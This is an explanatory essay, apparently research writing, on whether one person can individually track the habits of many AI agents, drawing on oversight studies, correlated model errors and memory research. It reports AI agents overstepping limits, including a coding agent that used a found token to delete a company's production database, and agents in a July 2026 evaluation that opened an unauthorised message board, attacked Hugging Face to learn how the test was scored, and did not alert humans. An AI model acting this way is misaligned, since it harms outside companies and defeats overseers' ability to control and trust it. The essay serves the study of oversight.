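# Limits of human social cognition when overseeing many distinct AI agents

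## What an overseer of many agents has to know

Social cognition is the thinking people do about other individuals, such as forming impressions of them, remembering what each one did, and guessing what they will do next. Some people now apply it to software as well. One person may be responsible for dozens of AI agents, occasionally thousands, each with its own task and perhaps its own name and manner of speaking. How companies should organize the supervision of agents depends a good deal on whether one person can know that many individually, which is a question for psychology as much as for computer science.

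### Agents and their overseers

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps. It usually combines a large language model, which turns the goal into a plan, with tools that carry out the plan by editing files, running commands or using websites. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) contrasts agents with ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Engineers can inspect a conventional program before anyone runs it, because the code already determines what it will do in each situation. An agent produces its plan while it works, so nobody can inspect the plan in advance. According to Foster, people can instead study the generator of the plans, which means learning how the agent tends to behave.

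An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and history. A persona is the name, voice and character that an agent presents. One model can run as many instances under many personas, so an overseer cannot tell from a list of names how many different characters are behind it.

An overseer is a person responsible for noticing and correcting bad behaviour by agents, which involves watching what they do, checking what they produce and, if necessary, stopping them. The legal analysis in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concentrates on the requirement that people be able to monitor agents in real time and override them when necessary. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the people responsible must be able to interpret what they see. Adding agents makes interpretation harder because there are more actions and messages to read, and because the meaning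 of any one message may depend on exchanges elsewhere.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh put knowledge first among the requirements for oversight. An overseer needs to know what the system can do and how it fails, see enough of its actions, have real control over it, and be able to step in while that still helps. Stepping in depends on the other three, since a pause button is no use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Passi and Singh complain that builders mostly supply the button and neglect the knowledge an overseer needs to use it.

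Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watch an agent's output and step in when needed. Their most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), had picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. 58% found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the answers suggest that overseers mostly correct misunderstandings and find it tiring to keep track of their agents' work.

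### Why outputs are not enough

If checking the agents' work were enough, an overseer would not need to know anything about any particular agent, and the limits of human memory would hardly matter.

Checking an agent's output is sometimes enough. A mathematical proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step, is right or wrong no matter what kind of agent wrote it. Most work can't be checked this way. Passi and Singh describe a benchmark task in which an agent had to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and with the light off. The correct procedure was to average each fly's speed and then average across flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the final numbers fell within tolerance and the researchers at first counted the run as a success. They found the shortcut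 only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. With other flies, the same shortcut could have produced a badly wrong result.

Careful checking does not guarantee that an overseer will find defects, either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose work could contain silent defects, which produce no error message. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the fault. Their confidence stayed level from task to task while their success at finding defects varied a great deal, so they could not use their confidence to judge whether they had looked in the right place.

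An overseer could read everything the agents write, but the reading time adds up quickly. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five specialised agents, on a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce an answer of two city names. Auditing that answer would mean reading a 7,230-word log, which takes about half an hour.

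So an overseer has to choose where to look, and knowing the agents' dispositions helps with that choice. A disposition is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes a case from April 2026. PocketOS, a car rental platform, had given a coding agent a routine job in a staging environment, a space for trying out changes away from the live service. When the agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials, it deleted a storage volume using an access token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. The company lost its production database and the backups. An overseer who expected this agent to look for another way in whenever a login failed would have locked the token away, or watched the agent's logins and left the rest of its work unmonitored. But a single incident does not establish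 a tendency, so somebody would have had to see the agent meet several failed logins before forming that expectation.

Dispositions can also be harder to notice than that. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured whether models that depend on another agent's work check it less once that agent has proved reliable, whether they re-check everything or only the suspect work after a failure, and how long their suspicion lasts. Models differed sharply and repeatably, and an overseer could not have learned of these differences from the models' scores on capability tests.

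### How many agents run under how few people

The number of agents one person oversees has grown quickly. *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) reports that a single engineer on the team behind Kiro, Amazon Web Services' agentic software product, may have as many as 50 agents running at once. That maximum comes from Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro. Kam also says the engineer's job is to arrange the work so that each agent is interrupted as little as possible. This is good engineering, but it gives the engineer fewer chances to get to know any of the agents. Passi and Singh instead want deliberate points of friction where someone has to look.

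OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, is at the far end of the range. Its agents solved the problem in September 2026. The company ran up to 10,000 agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), while its researchers carried useful ideas from one group of agents to another. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's own count of 2.7 million messages among the agents and about 130 billion output tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. A person who spent one second on each message would need 750 hours, or about a month without sleep, to get through them all, whereas the agents reached their solution about 88 hours after the first of them started.

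These are showpieces, and ordinary practice is smaller in scale. Groth (2026), in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, describes a normal day with several agents running at once, one on a bug, one on a new feature, one on the website and one on marketing. Even at that scale, Groth struggled to remember which agent was working on which part of the code and had to pass information between them manually. Groth quotes another developer who runs up to ten agents and switches between conversations all day.

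Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, guesses that a human can keep proper track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, but offers no measurement to support that figure. If it is even roughly right, the engineer with fifty agents is far over the limit. Davenport would outlaw large swarms, citing among other things the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

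### Four employees and four hundred

Suppose a manager hires four bookkeepers. Within a few weeks she learns that when a receipt is missing, one of them guesses the amount and carries on, while another stops and asks. These are dispositions, or tendencies to act in a certain way in particular circumstances. When no receipts are missing, the two keep equally good books, and a manager who had seen only such weeks would think them interchangeable. Because this manager has seen how they handle missing receipts, she reads the guesser's ledger twice and leaves the other's alone. Judging a particular person or agent by its own record rather than by its group is called individuation.

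Once a manager has four hundred workers, she no longer knows which of them guess. But she may well believe that those from a certain staffing agency cut corners, and judge a ledger from one of them accordingly. Psychologists call this category-based judgement, which means judging an individual by what one believes about their group. Stereotyping is the familiar case. The belief may be true of the group, and it may even be the best information she has.

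Either way, she trusts each bookkeeper to some degree, and each is reliable to some degree. Trust calibration is how well the two match. Foster describes how an overseer can trust a fallible agent too much or a reliable one too little. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that trust has to be matched to reliability case by case, by accepting correct work and overriding incorrect work, since someone who trusts or distrusts the whole system is not telling one from the other. It also notes that overseers are hard to audit, because a list of approvals looks the same whether the person examined each item or approved them all without checking.

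Some invented figures show what is at stake. Let each of the four hundred make 100 entries a week. Of these bookkeepers, 360 get one entry in a hundred wrong, and the remaining forty, the guessers, get 41 in a hundred wrong. The error rate for the whole staff is then

(360 × 1% + 40 × 41%) ÷ 400 = 5%.

A manager who believes that her bookkeepers are right 95% of the time is correct about their average but wrong about every individual. She trusts 360 of them slightly too little and the 40 guessers far too much. The mistake also wastes her time. If she can check 400 entries a week and draws them at random from all the ledgers, she will find about 20 errors. If she knows who the guessers are and checks only their ledgers, she will find about 164, roughly eight times as many for the same amount of work.

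The example makes the comparison with AI look closer than it is, because the four hundred bookkeepers are different people, while fifty coding agents may all be instances of one model. If they are, it is not obvious that there are any individuals among them to know.

### The argument

The case against relying on personal acquaintance with each agent has four premises and a conclusion.

The first premise is that the agents under one overseer differ in dispositions that matter. This is false if the agents that one person typically oversees behave so alike that knowing one is enough to know the rest.

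The second premise is that a person can hold accurate, up-to-date impressions of only a few individuals. This is false if ordinary overseers can correctly predict how each of several dozen agents will behave in a given situation, and keep doing so as the agents change.

The third premise is that overseers with more agents than they can know individually judge each agent by its group. This is false if they keep using each agent's own record, or suspend judgement about the agents they do not know.

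The fourth premise is that an overseer who judges agents by their group will misplace trust. This premise is false if beliefs about a group predict its members' behaviour about as well as the members' own records do.

Oversight of many agents should therefore not rest on a person's impression of each one. Even if all four premises are granted, this conclusion fails if every workable alternative would let through more bad behaviour than relying on those impressions.

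The claim that group judgement misleads depends on the claim that agents differ. If the members of a group are nearly identical, a belief about the group applies to each of them, and both of these premises fail. The argument is strongest when a group looks uniform from outside but contains a few members unlike the rest, as with the forty guessers.

The premise about impressions also concerns the overseer's knowledge, not their time. Human factors researchers have a separate measure, fan-out, for how many robots or agents one person can run at once before performance drops below a set standard. The two limits can differ. An engineer might have time for twenty agents but know the habits of only three. A better dashboard or a faster approval screen would then let the engineer handle more agents without knowing any of them better.

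Under this conclusion, people remain in charge. The overseer still needs information about the agents' dispositions, since without it they would be back to drawing entries at random, but their own memory is not the right place to keep it.

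## What counts as one agent

The first premise of the argument is that the agents under one overseer differ in dispositions that matter. A bookkeeper is easy to count as one agent because the memory, character, name and job all belong to one person. In an AI agent, these parts can be changed separately. Engineers can replace the model and keep the name, for example, so whether two agents differ depends on which part one compares.

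### Model, instance, persona and role

A model consists of weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and all its instances share them. The weights determine what an agent can do and how it tends to act when its instructions leave the choice open. An overseer's messages cannot change the weights, but the developer can train the model further or replace it, and then every instance changes at once. Models that share a family name may still behave differently. In its technical report on the July 2026 incident, OpenAI counts a model as distinct from a related one because it had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

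An instance's history distinguishes it from other copies of the same model, so two instances begin to diverge as soon as they receive different messages. The software that runs the agent may condense older parts of this history to save space, and a crash may erase some of it. The instance usually ends when its task does, and what an overseer learned about that particular instance is then no longer useful.

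A persona is often just a paragraph in an agent's instructions, though it can affect how the agent behaves as well as how it sounds. Anyone who can edit the instructions can rewrite that paragraph or copy it into another model's instructions.

A role is a job in a team, along with its tools and permissions. It determines which situations an agent encounters and how much damage the agent can do in them. An agent that only edits documentation might have the same habits as the one that deleted PocketOS's database, but nobody would find out because it never encounters a failed login.

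Suppose an agent called Ada deletes files too readily. If the tendency comes from the weights, other instances of the model probably share it, and the overseer should restrict them all. If it comes from a confusing message early in the session, a restart may fix it. If it comes from a line in Ada's persona about being decisive, somebody can remove that line. Or Ada may be the only agent whose job involves deleting files, in which case it has no special tendency. An overseer who concludes only that Ada is careless can't choose among these remedies.

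### Ten names for one model

Suppose ten instances of one model review a company's code under ten different names. If all ten approve a change, how many opinions does the company have?

Researchers have approached this question by checking whether agents make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) used language models from four families as forecasters and compared which of 50 questions each agent got wrong. A correlation of 1 would mean that two agents erred on exactly the same questions, and 0 that one agent's errors were no guide to the other's. Agents that shared a model had a correlation of 0.68, against 0.40 for agents on different models. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent forecasters that would supply as much information:

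effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

The effective number of independent agents is N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r), where N is the number of agents and r is the correlation between their errors. Ten agents on one model, with a correlation of 0.68, count as about 1.4 independent agents, and ten on different models count as about 2.2. Adding agents hardly helps because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r. At a correlation of 0.68, even a thousand agents count as about 1.5. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a ceiling of this kind for agents that share a base model, and notes that varying their prompts cannot remove the errors they share.

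The size of the correlation between errors depends on the task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities. On its main set of questions, errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. On another set, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.37. Some runs happened to use differently worded prompts. These differences affected errors far less than the choice of model did, accounting for up to 11% of the variation in errors in six of the models.

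*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) comes closer to measuring bad conduct than studies of wrong answers do. It recorded when agents seriously broke a behavioural contract, a set of rules for what an agent must do. It compared pairs of agents on the same model, on two models from one vendor, and on models from different vendors. Failures were correlated in every arrangement. The correlation was weakest in pairs that used different vendors' models and worked in parallel, but even there the odds of one agent failing were about 18 times higher when the other had failed. It was strongest when one agent handed its work to another on the same model, where the odds were about 784 times higher. Some of those failures may have been passed along with the work, but that can't explain the correlation between parallel agents, which never saw each other's output. The study concludes that a second instance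 of the same model "buys almost no independent evidence".

The company with ten reviewers has therefore obtained slightly more than one opinion.

### How far different models differ

Buying models from several vendors adds less variety than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard (random guessing would give 13%) and 60% of the time on the second (random guessing would give 33%). Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models that were individually more accurate. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer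 on 99.87% of their shared errors, although neither company had announced any connection between them. An overseer who chose those two for variety would have gained very little of it.

Different models also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These are older models, but if Kim and colleagues are right that more accurate models make more similar errors, newer ones may be even more alike.

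The family a model comes from is a poor guide to how it will differ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models from five families judge true and false claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. To see how little that gap is worth, take two models that each accept 20% of false claims. The share that both accept is

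p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is 20%. With independent errors this gives 4%. A correlation of 0.36 raises it to 9.8%, and 0.26 to 8.2%. In the actual data the two rates were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and a different way of reading the models' activity even reversed the order. Individual pairs, meanwhile, ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

That last range matters for the first premise. Models with correlated errors tend to get the same questions wrong, but one can still make errors much more often than the other. Two bookkeepers may both find foreign receipts hard, for example, while one makes five times as many mistakes. Models that look alike in these studies can therefore differ in ways an overseer should know about.

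Agents may also act alike because they are in the same position. For example, fifty agents may stop work at once because a password has expired. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a financial market and divided the similarity among trading agents into a part due to model family, a part due to shared circumstances, and a remainder specific to each agent. All the agents started with the same holdings, so they ran out of cash or stock at similar times and reacted similarly, whatever their model family.

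### When the name stays the same

A vendor may replace the model behind a company's support assistant while keeping the assistant's name and friendly tone. The assistant still has the same role, handling refunds with the same permissions, but what the overseer had learned about its habits may no longer apply.

*ContextEcho* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It placed 23 models in the middle of recorded coding sessions and measured how far each departed from its usual character. Some changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Neither the model's family nor its level of reasoning predicted the size of the change. Because the models had not produced these sessions, the results do not show how each would change over a session of its own. But a new model can respond differently to a conversation it takes over from an old one, so the overseer of the support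 assistant should start a new record the morning after the switch.

An agent can also lose its persona instructions while its model stays the same. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) starts from a fault users reported in several agent programs. When an agent resumed an old session, the program failed to reload the standing instructions that assigned its persona, although the persona still appeared throughout the earlier conversation. An overseer reading the log would see the familiar name and no sign that the instructions were missing.

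An agent's character can shift without any malfunction. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a model's internal activity while another AI system played the user, in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of several kinds of topic. The model stayed close to its usual helpful character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved far from it in those about therapy or philosophy. ContextEcho did find drift in coding, but it followed sessions for up to 1,500 steps, so the two results are compatible. Condensing the history 169 times across 57 sessions did not reset the drift, and the average change was too small to matter.

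Other research finds that assigned roles fade over time. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews work in which models gradually stopped behaving as their users had asked and returned to their defaults. The most striking result is a marked drift within eight rounds, but *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) makes clear that it comes from LLaMA-2-70B, a much older model, talking to itself. If current agents also drift back towards their defaults, ten personas on one model will become more alike over the day.

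Instructions can still make a large difference while they are in effect. In the prediction-market study, some agents had instructions to bet against the truth, and their errors had a correlation of −0.33 with those of the honest agents.

### Subagents and stand-ins

An agent may divide its work among subagents, which are instances it starts for one job and then discards. OpenAI's models can do this through an official collaboration tool. An overseer will rarely see enough of one subagent to learn its habits, and a subagent that made a mistake may no longer exist when the mistake is found. The directing agent and its way of wording assignments last longer, so it makes sense to treat the director and its subagents as one agent, much as a client holds a building contractor responsible for day labourers. Otherwise, when the director sends one vague instruction to twenty subagents, the overseer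 will mistake the resulting errors for the faults of twenty unreliable agents.

Twin agents are harder to classify because each has a human original. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, use the term for an agent that represents a particular colleague's knowledge, opinions and way of communicating while that colleague is away. Suppose an absent engineer's twin tells a teammate that the engineer would postpone a release, and the teammate doubts it. The message would look the same under any of three explanations. The twin's picture of the engineer may be incomplete or wrong (a schema gap), or the teammate may not know what the engineer thinks (an epistemic gap). The answer could also be a model artifact, meaning that the model made it up or drifted from its instructions.

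The cause of a problem determines how far it extends. A model artifact could appear in every twin that runs on the model, a schema gap affects only one twin, and an epistemic gap is not the agent's fault. Andersson and Elmqvist argue that colleagues cannot learn when a twin is likely to be wrong, because they have no independent access to the person's views. That seems too strong when the engineer is back on Monday and can answer for herself, though the team may have postponed the release by then. Andersson and Elmqvist also suggest, more practically, that a twin should point to the document behind each claim, so that a colleague can compare the claim with what the engineer wrote. All of this comes from design discussions about an unfinished system, and nobody has yet measured how often each cause occurs.

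### The July 2026 incident

The largest natural test of the first premise so far came about by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on its own task, but some found an unauthorised way to leave one another messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two members of the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, with most of them trying to learn how the test was scored.

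METR estimates that about 95% of the attackers were instances of one internal research model and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Sol made up about 10% of the transcripts OpenAI found by searching for use of the board. Sol agents may therefore have been less inclined to join the attack, but the two models' agents may also have had different tasks and budgets.

Seven hundred of the 1,200 agents joined the attack, but many of the others were not active when it happened. Of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board during this period, more than 90% joined. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to do so.

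Among the exceptions, one agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another took part but would not restart or delete the company's machines. A third vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it complied. Some agents volunteered to ruin their own chances of passing the test so that the rest could learn from the result, while others agreed only under pressure. One acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

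Because the agents shared so much of the model, these differences must come largely from what each had encountered, or from chance, since language models choose their words partly at random. The coordinator had the same task as the board's founder, a much larger budget, and the founder's notes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no model had ever solved. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part. Even an agent's reluctance could depend on the latest message. One agent held back because it had no authority to attack an outside company, then proceeded when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

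OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in OpenAI's products. No measured difference between individual agents in the incident was that large.

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them too long to read in full. They had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search every transcript for particular kinds of behaviour, then checked selected passages themselves. At first they did not know whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent. With fuller records, they traced a random sample of 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them, which persuaded them that most names consistently referred to one agent. The agents had trouble with identity too. After one admitted to impersonating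 another by mistake, several began to sign their messages. Another lost part of its history in a reset and found messages it did not remember sending.

Much remains uncertain. The analysis agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and the agents tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. They also ran on a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had misled it. The records covered only a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Most important for an overseer, OpenAI had withdrawn the main model, so METR could not run it again, and nobody knows whether the agent that refused would do so a second time.

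### Where to expect differences

An overseer should expect lasting differences mainly between agents that run on different models or have different instructions and surrounding software. *Trust Between AI Agents* found repeatable differences between models in how they check one another's work. There is little sign of lasting differences between instances that start out identical, though they diverge later as they encounter different things. An engineer who runs fifty agents on one model with one set of instructions has to learn something closer to one character than fifty, and can learn about it from all of them at once.

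The first premise therefore holds for a mixed collection of agents but is doubtful for a uniform one. This makes the overseer's task easier than the bookkeepers suggested, provided that the overseer keeps one record for each combination of model version and instructions. An agent's name may help the overseer find it in a log, but is little help in predicting what the agent will do. Whether the group's record is accurate enough to use for each member depends on how much the members vary.

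An agent in a uniform collection can still behave differently from the rest, and the best place to look for it is among agents in unusual situations. In July 2026, a list of agents with unsolved tasks and large budgets would have been more useful to OpenAI than a file on each of the 1,200 agents, all of which were less than a week old.

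## How many individuals a person can remember

The argument's second premise is that a person can hold accurate, up-to-date impressions of only a few individuals. Two well-known estimates seem to contradict this. One is that a person knows about 5,000 faces, and the other is that a person can keep up about 150 relationships. Both numbers are well above the fifty agents an engineer might oversee.

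Recognising someone, keeping up a relationship with them and knowing how they last behaved are separate abilities. An overseer needs the third, which neither figure measures. The manager of four hundred bookkeepers might recognise all of them and be on friendly terms with a hundred, but not know which of them guessed the last time a receipt went missing.

### Five thousand faces

In *How many faces do people know?*, Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton (2018) combined two tests to estimate how many faces a person remembers. In the first, 25 students spent an hour listing people they knew personally and another hour listing famous people. They could include anyone whose face they could picture or expected to recognise, and a description such as "school janitor" was enough if they didn't know the name. On average, they listed 362 acquaintances and 290 famous people. They were still adding entries when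 the time ran out, but more and more slowly. Extrapolating this slowdown to the point where they would have no one left to add gave estimates of 549 acquaintances and 395 famous people, or 944 in total.

People can recognise many more faces than they can recall, and the second test measured the difference. The same students looked at two photographs of each of 3,441 public figures, and a face counted only if they recognised it in both. They recognised 4.62 of these public figures for every one they had listed. Multiplying the number of faces listed by this ratio gave about 4,240, which Jenkins and colleagues rounded up to 5,000 because they wanted only the order of magnitude. Every participant's estimate was between 1,000 and 10,000.

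The weakest step in the estimate is applying a ratio measured on celebrities to friends and neighbours, but the total would still run to thousands if the true ratio for acquaintances were half as large. The estimate is less useful for an overseer because the students only had to know whether they had seen a face before. A commuter can recognise a fellow passenger for years without learning their name or how they behave when a train is cancelled.

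### One hundred and fifty relationships

Robin Dunbar, an evolutionary psychologist at Oxford, arrived at the figure of 150 by studying monkeys and apes. Primates with a large neocortex (the outer layer of the brain) compared with the rest of the brain tend to live in large groups. Dunbar argues that brain size limits group size because managing more relationships takes more brain capacity. He fitted a line to the primate data and used it to estimate the group size for a human brain. In *Dunbar's number*, an article for the general public in The Conversation, he explains that the figure covers "quality relationships" and leaves out acquaintances.

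Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated Dunbar's analysis with more data and newer statistical methods. Their estimates of the average human group ranged from 16 to 109, depending on the method. The 95% intervals, which indicate how far off an estimate could plausibly be, ran from 4 to 520 with one kind of method and from 2 to 336 with the other. Lindenfors and colleagues also point out that the line predicts an average group size, whereas people usually quote the number as a maximum.

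Dunbar replied in *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On* that primates fall into four bands, each with its own steeper line. The usual way of fitting a line assumes that all primates follow the same one and that the brain measurements contain no error. A single line through all four bands is too flat, so it predicts too small a group for humans, who are at the far end of the graph. On Dunbar's data, a single line predicts a group of 82. The line for the band containing apes and humans predicts 152, with an interval of 100 to 227, and the groups that people actually form average about 154.

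This match is less impressive than it looks because the line that gives 152 appears to have been fitted to data that included humans. Dunbar also gives an equation for apes alone, which predicts about 140, but the apes on the graph belong to only four genera. The critics' wider interval is fair, although Dunbar objects that they should have used the narrower one for the average group size at a given brain size. Each point on the graph is the average for a whole genus, and humans would be one more point, so the interval has to allow for how far the points scatter around the line. For the single line through Dunbar's data, the wider interval runs from 26 to 246.

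The critics replied, also in The Conversation, that the line-fitting method Dunbar recommends gave 290 for all primates and 404 for monkeys and apes only when they applied it to their own data. They argued that the approach can produce almost any number, and they did not propose either figure as the true limit.

Direct counts of people's relationships are better evidence than predictions from primate brains. Dunbar's *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* (2020) collects studies of Christmas card lists, wedding guest lists, telephone calls and other traces of social life. Average network sizes ranged from 78 to 250, with an overall mean of about 154. So people may well keep up about 150 relationships.

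This limit may depend on time as well as memory, since friends expect visits and phone calls. *The social brain hypothesis* (Dunbar, 2024) attributes the structure of personal networks to a trade-off between the time relationships take and the benefits they bring. In *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 906 people how they divided their social energy among their closest five, fifteen and 150 relationships, and the answers varied widely. Online tools have done little to enlarge people's networks, which *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* (2024) attributes to limits on both time and memory.

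Dunbar's figure of 150 relationships could be too low for AI agents, because an overseer does not have to stay friends with them. It could also be far too high, because people keep up friendships for years without being able to predict how a friend would handle a missing receipt. The Swedish tax agency reorganised around the number, but accounts differ on how. According to Dunbar, it gave each officer 150 clients, few enough to know personally. According to Lindenfors and colleagues, it kept its offices within the 150-person limit. That arrangement overlooks the friends and family of staff, who also count towards the limit. A company that assigned 150 AI agents to each overseer would have no good evidence that a person could know that many.

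### What did Ulrich do last time?

Remembering who did what is the ability that matters most for oversight, but it has had less publicity. Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues (2011) tested it in *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies* because theories of cooperation often take it for granted. For example, the famous tit-for-tat strategy is to cooperate with a partner at first and then copy whatever that partner did last time, which works only if the person using it remembers what each partner did. An overseer who checks an agent closely after a lapse and relaxes after good work is following a similar rule and needs to remember the same kind of information about each agent.

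The researchers recruited 216 young adults from Berlin universities. Each participant saw photographs of simulated partners, each shown for five seconds with a name and an action, such as "Ulrich cooperates". After the whole group had appeared once, the partners reappeared in random order. Each time, the participant had ten seconds to recall the partner's last action and earned five cents for a correct answer. The screen then showed the partner's new action, which the participant had to remember for the next round. The groups contained five, ten or fifteen partners, and participants met each partner five, ten or fifteen times.

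Participants gave wrong answers in 9.5% of trials with five partners, 22.5% with ten and 24% with fifteen. There were only two possible answers, so a participant who guessed would be right about half the time. An error rate of 24% therefore means that participants were guessing in about 48% of trials.

| Partners | Wrong answers | Trials spent guessing | Partners remembered, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
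| 5 | 9.5% | 19% | 4 |
| 10 | 22.5% | 45% | 5 or 6 |
| 15 | 24% | 48% | 8 |

The last column multiplies the number of partners by the share of trials without guessing. This product keeps rising as the number of partners grows, so there is no sign that memory has a fixed number of slots. A participant with fifteen partners knew the last action of more individuals than a participant with five did, but was in effect guessing for nearly half of the fifteen. Guessing increases sharply somewhere between five and ten partners, which is at least compatible with Davenport's conjecture that a person can keep proper track of fewer than ten agents.

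Errors also depended on how many other partners had appeared since the last meeting. For the groups of ten and fifteen, Stevens and colleagues fitted the curve

p = 1 − 0.92 × (1 + n)^−0.08

where p is the chance of a wrong answer and n is the number of encounters with other partners in between. When the same partner appears twice in a row, n is 0 and the chance of an error is 8%. With one encounter in between, it is

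1 − 0.92 × 2^−0.08 = 13%.

In a group of ten, an average of nine other encounters separate two meetings with the same partner, and the curve gives an error rate of about 23%. In a group of fifteen, the average is fourteen encounters and the error rate is about 26%. The curve flattens quickly, with the first intervening encounter adding five percentage points and the tenth through fourteenth together adding only two to three. Extrapolating to a group of fifty, with 49 encounters in between, gives an error rate of about 33%, which would mean the participant was guessing two times out of three, but nobody in the experiment had more than fifteen partners.

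The groups of five needed a separate curve, 1 − 0.96 × (1 + n)^−0.04. After four intervening encounters, it gives an error rate of 10%, compared with 19% on the curve for the larger groups. Since the number of intervening encounters is the same, the difference presumably comes from having more partners to mix up. If agents are like partners in this respect, an overseer with thirty of them could mistake one for another even after dealing with only a few others in between.

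Meeting the partners more often did not help. Errors rose over the first three or four rounds and then fell, perhaps because participants had invented tricks by then. Many memorised only the cooperators, or only the non-cooperators, and inferred the rest. Some added a letter to a partner's name, so Tim became "Timk" after cooperating (*kooperiert* in German). One imagined the cooperators as members of a gang and tried to dislike the traitors.

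Tit-for-tat did badly with this much forgetting. When Stevens and colleagues simulated populations of players who forgot at the rate given by the curve for larger groups, a strategy of never cooperating took over in 83% of the runs. An overseer would have the same problem of applying a sensible rule to the wrong individuals, even though they aren't playing that game.

Real oversight could be harder than this because the participants had nothing else to do and only minutes passed between meetings, whereas an overseer may return to an agent after a weekend. It could also be easier because the experiment made every action equally bland, while some real actions are memorable. Everyone at PocketOS presumably remembers which agent deleted the database. A less dramatic action, such as quietly skipping a test, is more like those in the experiment.

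### Making errors more expensive

Five cents may have been too little to make the participants in Berlin try hard. In *Is Cooperative Memory Special?*, Winke and Stevens (2017) repeated the task with ten partners and changed the payments for some participants, who earned ten cents for remembering that a partner had cooperated and lost five for forgetting that a partner had not. These participants answered correctly 80.8% of the time, compared with 81.5% for those on the original payments.

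Both sums are tiny, and a technical fault left only 48 people in the analysis. A serious threat to somebody's business might make them concentrate harder. But the finding fits Stevens and colleagues' explanation that the errors arise because similar memories interfere with one another. If that explanation is right, telling overseers how much depends on their vigilance will not improve their recall much.

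The same participants also had to remember which partners had read a newspaper at breakfast, and they did about as well as they did at remembering cooperation (81.4% against 80.9%). This suggests that the errors come from ordinary memory for who did what rather than from a special faculty for dealing with friends and cheats. That makes it more reasonable to apply these experiments to software.

In a second experiment, 80 students in Nebraska answered 67.1% correctly with ten partners, which means they were guessing about two-thirds of the time. People with more social contacts did somewhat better in both experiments, although in the first this appeared only after the researchers removed two extreme cases. The correlation in Nebraska was 0.32, so contacts accounted for about a tenth of the variation in memory. The number of social contacts would therefore be a poor way for a company to identify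 overseers with good memories.

### Partners with a settled character

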